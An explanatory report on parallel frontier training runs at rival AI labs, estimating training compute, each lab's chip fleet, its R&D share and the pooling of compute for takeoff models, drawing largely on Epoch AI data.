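# Parallel frontier training runs at rival AI labs and what they mean for takeoff models

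## What does it mean for rival labs to duplicate each other's training runs?

Several companies train large AI models of roughly the same ability at roughly the same time, each on its own chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI probably had the most computing power of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. Frontier labs are developers whose best models are the most capable in the world or close to it. The leading Chinese developers are also frontier labs, though they have far fewer chips than these five.

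Each lab builds its own model, so much of the work that one lab's chips do in a given month resembles work on a rival's chips. This overlap doesn't matter for some purposes, such as estimating how much electricity AI consumes, which only requires adding up all the chips. Forecasting how capable the best model will be next year is harder, because no single model benefits from all those chips.

### How large is a training run?

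Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The model first learns from a very large body of data, a stage called pre-training. Developers then refine it for particular skills and behaviour in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count both stages as part of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases.

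The unit of size is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run measures how big the run was. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, Epoch AI works with a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies seldom publish such totals, so outsiders often work them out from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

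Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, gives a sense of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s and lasted between 90 and 165 days. Assuming 70,000 chips, 120 days, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, and 30% utilisation, the run used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP (70,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 10,368,000 seconds). This is an illustrative calculation from Epoch's inputs, not an Epoch estimate. The utilisation figure is a guess, and at 15% the total would be half as large.

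Labs also use chips of many makes and generations, which differ in speed, so Epoch converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (The peak in the GPT-4.5 example is half that because it is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and slower.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two thirds of an H100.

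H100e measures a fleet's capacity at one moment, while FLOP measures the work the fleet has done. H100e is based on the speeds in manufacturers' specifications, so two fleets with the same H100e may complete different amounts of training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs at the same time, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. In practice, the leading labs use their chips for many things at once.

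### What else does a lab do with its chips?

The final training run accounts for a small part of a lab's compute spending, though it gets the most attention because it produces a named product. Before that run, the lab does experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training text written by other models), tests which ideas still work in larger models, and trains models it never releases. R&D compute covers all of this work and the final run. Most of the lab's remaining compute goes to inference, which means running a finished model, mainly to answer users.

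The most detailed breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. Denain and Wu put final training runs of released models at 9.6% of the R&D compute spending, which is about $0.48 billion, or 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending of $6.8 billion. These numbers are uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and because Epoch had to guess over how many years the company was spreading one of its research costs.

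Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern, although OpenAI's R&D budget was more than twenty times as large as either company's. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. All three percentages are shares of spending. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

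The split between R&D and inference changes over time. By Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI gave more compute to R&D than to inference in 2024 and divided it about evenly in 2025. Anthropic leaned further towards R&D in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at most 27% of the company's compute spending went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute there as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish their compute allocation, which would leave outsiders with less to infer.

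The line between training and inference is also not sharp. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce many answers before anyone can reward the good ones, so a large part of that training is technically inference. Whether the work counts as training or inference depends on its purpose.

Because a final run uses such a small share of a lab's R&D compute, it can shrink while the lab's total R&D compute grows. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Anyone comparing rival labs should say whether they mean the labs' largest runs or their whole R&D budgets.

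### What does a takeoff model compute?

A model's ability depends on both physical compute and the quality of its training algorithms, which researchers keep improving to get the same result from fewer operations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by "software", meaning the quality of the training algorithms. In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software. A lab that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms therefore doubles its effective compute, even if it adds no chips.

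A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it, or beyond. Davidson's version estimates how many years pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. It starts with an assumption about how much more effective compute the more capable AI needs for training (his best guess is 10,000 times more). It then simulates how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows as people spend more on it, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The simulation includes a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research, which brings the next stage sooner. The median result in his simulations is about three years.

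The compute in the largest single training run has to grow enough to close the gap. Davidson estimates spending on that run by multiplying global spending on AI compute by the fraction that goes to training. If that fraction includes training at several labs, the result combines their separate runs and overstates spending on the largest one.

### Which kinds of compute can be added up?

Pooled compute is the total compute of several developers, treated as if one developer used it. Whether pooling makes sense depends on what the compute is used for.

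Adding rival labs' compute together makes the least sense for final training runs. If two labs each use 10^26 FLOP to train a model, the total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither model is as capable as one trained with that total would be. Both runs start from scratch and use most of their compute to learn the same grammar, facts and programming languages. There is no established way to combine the two finished models into the one that a single run of twice the size would have produced. The second lab may save some work by training on the first model's answers, but that does not make the largest run any larger. A forecaster estimating the compute used to train the best model should therefore count only the largest run.

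A research experiment produces knowledge, for instance that a certain change to the training method stops helping above a certain size. If a rival has already established this, finding it out again adds little beyond some reassurance. If the rival was testing something else, the two results add up. For example, if two labs test 100 ideas each and 60 of those ideas are on both lists, they run 200 experiments but test only 140 different ideas. The labs' combined research compute is therefore an upper limit on the useful total, which is lower the more their experiments overlap.

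When labs around the world test 140 ideas, each lab doesn't automatically get all 140 results. Denain and Wu list several ways results spread: publications and rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, studying that model's behaviour to infer how it was built, and learning that something is possible. A lab that picks up results this way can skip the experiments behind them, so we would expect developers behind the frontier to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this. Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that the data cover only three companies.

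Rival labs' models mostly do different work when they run inference. One company's model might draft a contract while another's debugs a program, so twice the chips serve about twice the requests, whoever owns them. This matters for takeoff models because they track more than the ability of the best system. Davidson counts a task as one that AI could readily automate only if there are enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires. The relevant quantity for that test is the labs' combined compute, provided that the rival models are all good enough for the task. The exception is inference that a lab uses for its own research. Copies of a model can repeat a rival's experiments just as human researchers can, so their compute should be counted with the experiments.

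### The pooling ratio

The pooling ratio, a simple measure of how far a pool exceeds its largest member, is the pool's total compute divided by the largest lab's compute. If four labs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, the ratio is 100 / 40 = 2.5. Modeling the four as one developer would therefore overstate the leading lab's compute by a factor of 2.5.

The ratio equals one divided by the leader's share of the pool. It ranges from 1, when there is only one lab, to the number of labs, when all of them are equal. Small labs hardly affect it. A fifth lab with 5 units would raise the ratio in the example from 2.5 to 105 / 40, or about 2.6. A merger between the largest labs has a much greater effect. If the labs with 40 and 30 units joined, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 100 / 70, or about 1.4.

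The same four labs can have one ratio for all their compute and another for their final training runs. Suppose the lab with 20 units puts 30% into its final run and the others put in 10%. The runs then use 4, 3, 6 and 1 units. Dividing their total, 14, by the largest, 6, gives a ratio of about 2.3. The largest run belongs to the third-largest lab. These percentages are invented, but the gap between OpenAI's share and MiniMax's shows that labs can divide their compute differently.

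The size of the pool also depends on whose compute is counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers of language models and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Suppose the four labs in the example held exactly half of a world total of 200 units. The world would then have five times the leader's compute, but only a factor of 2.5 would come from rivalry between frontier labs. The other factor of 2 would come from chips outside those labs, many of which are used for unrelated work.

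Rival training runs are duplicates in the sense that they do not add to the size of the largest one, but they may still be worth their cost, so a high pooling ratio does not show that anyone is wasting compute. A second model of the same class gives customers an alternative when the first is expensive or out of service, and it may be better at some tasks. The rivals' chips also might not exist if only one company could have made money from them. Giving all 100 units to one lab would not guarantee a final run 2.5 times as large, since the lab could use the extra chips for experiments or to serve more users.

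## How many models are trained at frontier scale, and by how many labs?

Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly known models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is about half its estimate for GPT-4. The edition that covers models through mid-2025 has 33 entries. A tally of the entries gives 12 developers, with 19 of the models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch found another 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP but might have used more.

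Several models on the list used barely more than 10^25 FLOP, while Grok-3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), it was the first model in Epoch's data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The table below shows each developer's largest model among the 25 for which the list gives a compute estimate. The tallies and percentages are this report's calculations from Epoch's entries.

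| Developer | Models on the list | Largest model with an estimate | FLOP | Share of Grok-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 14% |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Z.ai | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8% |
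| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5% |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5% |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4% |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2% |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2% |

Only five developers have a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training compute, and those five probably also have the most chips. Meta and Google are barely within that range. Meta's entry is a preliminary estimate for a model that was still in training at the time. Google's entry is a model from 2023 because Epoch gives no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, which may well be larger. DeepSeek is not among the five, so a lab can be a serious rival without training at this scale.

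### How do outsiders estimate a run's compute?

If a developer doesn't report how much compute it used to train a model, the estimate has to come from the hardware, the model's size and training data, or the model's test scores.

The hardware method estimates training compute from the number and type of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation in large runs is usually between 30% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so guessing it adds little error. The number of chips and the length of the run are harder to find. For GPT-4.5, values near the middle of Epoch's own ranges give about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the figure on its list.

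Epoch prefers to count operations directly when it knows the model's architecture and the amount of training data. The usual formula is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, which gives the six in the formula. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted each time. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch's total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts only the active ones.

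A developer can apply both methods to its own model and publish the result. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of models well below the frontier, does this under the EU's AI Act, whose stricter rules apply from 10^25 FLOP. Training the largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, so the model is below the threshold whatever the utilisation.

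The leading labs publish far less, so Epoch estimates the training compute of many of their models from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

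The benchmark method may also make rivals whose models perform alike look closer in training scale than they are. Two models with the same scores get roughly the same estimate, even if one took half as many operations to train.

Epoch grades the estimates in its database by how far off they may be. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is Speculative, so it is only a reasonable guess that the model falls within a factor of 10 of Grok-3. The same is true of GPT-4.5, Behemoth and Gemini Ultra, which are closer to that cutoff.

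### When do two releases count as one model?

Labs often build several products on one pre-trained base. Epoch tries to count training runs, not products. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because R1 is V3 with more post-training.

This rule is hard to apply to closed models. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, have separate entries on the list. Epoch thinks OpenAI built both on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that base was GPT-4o itself, which also has an entry, one pre-training run appears on the list three times.

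Releases that share a base model shouldn't all be counted as one run either, since post-training can now use so much compute that it is a large run in its own right. Under the guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a modified model counts as new if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. The cleanest way to estimate parallel effort is to count the base run once and add the post-training for each release, but labs seldom publish the numbers this requires.

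### How does a projection turn total compute into a number of models?

In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Epoch's median forecast that spring was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning assume that all the compute used for AI, including inference and experiments, grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of a forecast of 3.4, weighted at three quarters, and the 6.3 they measured for training compute between 2017 and 2023. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

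They then estimate the size of the largest run by assuming that it takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. This share has varied a lot. GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute in the 2020 data, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.

The rest of the compute goes to models according to their size relative to the largest. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, the share of compute spent on models of size m or smaller is:

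A(m) = m^k

In past data, k, which describes how compute is split between large and small models, was between 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and smaller models get the other 10%. In 2023, for example, the largest run was Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the runs in the data totaled 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. Models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP used about 1.22 × 10^26 of that. For future years, Kumar and Manning ran a simulation 1,000 times. It draws models at random from each size class until they use up the compute assigned to that class, then counts the models above the threshold.

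The number of models trained at frontier scale depends heavily on the largest run's share of training compute. Suppose labs use 10^30 FLOP for training in a year, including 9 × 10^29 for models in the top size class. If the largest run takes 5% of the total, it uses 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a typical model in its class uses about 1.6 × 10^28, and there is room for 56 of them. If the largest run takes 50%, there is room for five.

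Some of the other inputs are also doubtful. The 40% share for training is far above the roughly 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that seems to have gone into its final runs. The simulation still gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 on Epoch's list, so other errors may be cancelling this one out. Kumar and Manning also point out that their 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they chose the inputs using data from those same years, so this is weaker support than it seems.

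Epoch first projects the compute used in the largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes how many notable models appear each year and how their training compute compares with the largest run's. When Epoch used only data up to 2022 to predict the counts for 2024, the method was off by five models on average across four compute thresholds. Its range for the start of 2027 is still wide, from about 10 to about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP.

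### What do we know by late 2026?

Published compute estimates cover far too few models to test the forecasts properly. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which includes its chip estimates from September 2026, still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Across that summary and the list, only three models have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above that threshold.

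The gap mostly reflects missing estimates. Companies have stopped publishing the details that outsiders need to make them, and Epoch doesn't use the benchmark method on models that reason at length, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to Grok-3 would have reached 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, but no known run is close to that size.

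There are also reasons to think growth really did slow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch, who estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and using around half of them for three months would have left too few for experiments and users. Improving smaller models through post-training was cheaper, and OpenAI did this with GPT-5. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

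*My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI have each already trained a model with about 10^27 FLOP (Claude Mythos and a model codenamed Spud). It assumes a three-month run on 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to 200,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. None of these inputs comes from the companies, and with 16-bit arithmetic the total would be half as large. The scale is plausible, though. The discussion estimates that each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025, so such a run would take 4% to 8% of a year's compute. OpenAI's final training runs took a similar share of its compute spending in 2024.

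The EU may eventually provide a better count. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. No such list seems to be public yet. The list could also leave out models that companies keep for internal use. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) report a similar gap in their own data, since they could not tell how many large models labs had trained without announcing them.

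### Why not use a fixed threshold?

A fixed compute threshold marks the frontier only briefly. Rahman and colleagues found that developers released two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 but more than 40 in 2023. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will reach ten times today's record in about 17 months, yet today's record model will still count towards the total above the old threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only three will exceed 10^28.

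To measure parallel effort, it makes more sense to count the models close in size to the largest run of their time. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it came out. This threshold rises as models grow, but a model can qualify even if it is a hundred times smaller than the largest. Counting only models within a set factor of the largest run avoids this problem. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together span 6 to 35. They expect six to eight a year within a factor of about three.

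The medians hardly change from year to year, but this tells us little about competition between labs. It follows from how the forecast works. If the largest run takes a share s of training compute, a typical model in its size class takes s / √10, and the class as a whole gets about 90%. The number of models is therefore roughly 0.9 × √10 / s, or 2.8 / s, however much compute there is in total. Kumar and Manning's middle value for s is about 16%, which gives 18 models, not far from their result. (This formula is a simplification of their simulation.)

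They leaned towards low values of s because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of these, only xAI had a model within a factor of ten of the largest by mid-2025. Epoch's median scenario has fewer large models. It projects 11 a year near the largest run in 2030, after growth of 11% a year, which implies about seven in 2026 (11 / 1.11^4). Epoch's number seems more accurate. Its list has six models within a factor of ten of Grok-3, including Gemini Ultra from 2023 and the unfinished Behemoth. The six come from five labs, as two are Anthropic's.

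Even a count of this kind leaves out how much compute the runs used. On Epoch's list, the nine models below 2 × 10^25 FLOP add up to 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used for Grok-3. All 24 models with compute estimates other than Grok-3, released over more than two years, add up to about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.7 times Grok-3's total.

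## How much of the world's AI compute goes into parallel frontier training?

The final training runs of the five labs with the most chips took roughly 1.5% to 2.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all their R&D took 15% to 26%. Too few labs publish the size of their training runs to add up the compute directly, so this method starts with the labs' chips, which are easier to estimate, then works out how much of that capacity goes to R&D and how much of the R&D compute goes to final runs. Both ranges are calculations from published figures, mostly Epoch AI's, and are not Epoch's own estimates.

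### How many chips does each lab use?

In September 2026, Epoch AI released estimates of the chips, owned or rented, that each of the five labs was using for R&D and inference in December 2025. The last column of the table is calculated by simple division.

| Lab | H100e, median | 90% interval | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
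| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 100% |

The total would be 4.3 million if every lab were at the bottom of its interval and 8.8 million if every lab were at the top. Neither is likely, because most of the possible errors in one lab's estimate are unrelated to those in another's. If the errors are fully independent, the total is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million.

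OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into H100e requires knowing which chips OpenAI uses, because newer ones do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is worth about 1,210 H100e. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling shortly before. On that assumption, the whole fleet averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

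The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI was counting only the power that goes to computing equipment. If OpenAI was also counting cooling and other building loads, it had just over a million H100e. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 supports the higher estimate, because $16.3 billion at the rental prices of the time would have paid for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

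For Anthropic, Epoch relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI used the memo to argue that it had a structural lead over Anthropic in computing infrastructure, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide only about 750 H100e per megawatt. Some independent evidence supports the estimate. Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that runs mainly or entirely for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere.

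Anthropic's spending points to a smaller fleet, though. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. The gap may partly be because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. Tom's Hardware, citing the company's IPO filing, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. Its chips may also be cheaper per unit of compute than OpenAI's.

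SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, which its parent company SpaceX describes in its filings. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Smaller sites and rented chips added about 61,000. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000 because part of Colossus 2's second phase may already have been running in December.

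### Why are the Google and Meta figures the least certain?

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither company says how it divides them. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, three quarters of them in its own TPUs, and that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business that year. That half includes running DeepMind's models for business customers and renting chips to other companies. The other half covers DeepMind's research, consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot, and unrelated work such as choosing advertisements.

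Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% of 3.4 million H100 equivalents is about 1.6 million. The two percentages are mostly guesswork, and Epoch thinks DeepMind's overall share could be between a third and two thirds.

Some evidence suggests that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's compute. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mainly covers shared AI research, compared with $19 billion for all of OpenAI's R&D. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training uses roughly 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, DeepMind's total share, including inference, is probably above Epoch's median estimate. But recommender systems use a large part of Meta's chips, and Google's advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's, so it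 may also need a large part of Google's.

Epoch's estimate for Meta starts from 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.7 million were running. It assigns about half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds roughly 90,000 in rented chips. Epoch calls its range for the lab's share, 33% to 80%, "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. This doesn't settle how Meta divided its AI chips, because capital spending also pays for other equipment and Meta made the statement before it began recruiting heavily for its frontier lab.

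It isn't always clear what should count as a lab's compute. For example, Epoch includes the compute used for Google's AI-written search summaries in DeepMind's total. It also counts the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, but leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. These choices make the labs' totals harder to compare, but they have little effect on estimates of R&D compute because these chips only do inference.

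### How large is the world total, and what does the rest do?

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. An earlier count, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and came to just over 15 million. The later figures put sales at about 16 million by the third quarter of 2025, so the earlier count probably missed most of the fourth quarter's sales.

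Not all of these chips were running. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the servers must then be shipped to a data center and installed. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. About 16 million H100e were running in December 2025 if the delay between sale and use was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

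The five labs' 6.1 million H100e are 31% of all chips sold, 38% of those running if the total was 16 million, and 51% if it was 12 million. The 31% understates the labs' share because it compares chips in use with all chips sold. The 51% overstates it because the two-quarter delay behind the 12 million figure would also leave fewer of Google's and Meta's chips running. If 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were in operation, the low end of Epoch's ranges, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 0.84 million. The five labs' total would then be 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million, which agrees with Epoch's view that they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

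That leaves roughly 6 to 10 million running H100e outside the five labs. Hyperscalers, the few companies with huge data centers (such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), own most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they rent chips to customers, supply their own AI labs, and run AI features and recommender systems in their products, but it is unclear which use is the largest. By Epoch's median estimates, Meta had about 800,000 running H100e outside its frontier lab, mostly for recommendations. Google had about 1.8 million outside DeepMind, though this includes chips it rents to Anthropic, which are already counted in Anthropic's total.

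Other companies use chips to generate images and audio, to do research in biology and robotics, or to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Microsoft and Amazon train large models of their own, but Epoch doesn't know at what scale. Chinese developers also use part of the remainder.

### How much of the labs' compute goes to R&D?

Half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025. That half cost about $8 billion and was equivalent to about 900,000 H100s at the end of the year.

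Anthropic's filing allows a similar estimate for the first half of 2025. The company spent $2.33 billion on compute, of which at most $1.02 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $0.12 billion. That leaves at least $1.2 billion, just over half, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. So the two labs with usable figures, which together have 48% of the five labs' compute, each put about half of their own compute into R&D in 2025.

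The evidence is weaker for the other three labs. Alphabet's research spending suggests that DeepMind used roughly a million H100e for R&D, or 63% of its estimated total. Meta and SpaceXAI haven't published enough to support an estimate. If all five labs used half their compute for R&D, the total would be 3.06 million H100e. Using the separate figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and still assuming half for Meta and SpaceXAI, raises this only to about 3.3 million.

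### How much of R&D compute goes to final training runs?

None of the five labs has published a breakdown for 2025. The best evidence is still Denain and Wu's comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column of the table multiplies each company's R&D compute spending by the share that went to final training runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | Final runs |
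|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu estimate the cost of each final run from its size:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at 25% utilisation would take 1.12 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour and a range of utilisation in pre-training, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They match each year's spending with the models a company released a quarter later, because most of the work on a model comes before its release.

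The shares for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are uncertain for different reasons. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only the computing services it bought from others. If it also did research on its own servers, final runs took less than 12.3% of its total R&D compute.

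Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. If OpenAI's experiments got half as much work out of each chip-hour as its final runs did, then 9.6% of the spending would have paid for about 17.5% of the FLOP. Spending is still the better guide here, because a lab pays for a chip whether it is busy or idle. The share of spending is therefore close to the share of capacity that final runs take up.

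### What share of the world's compute is in parallel runs?

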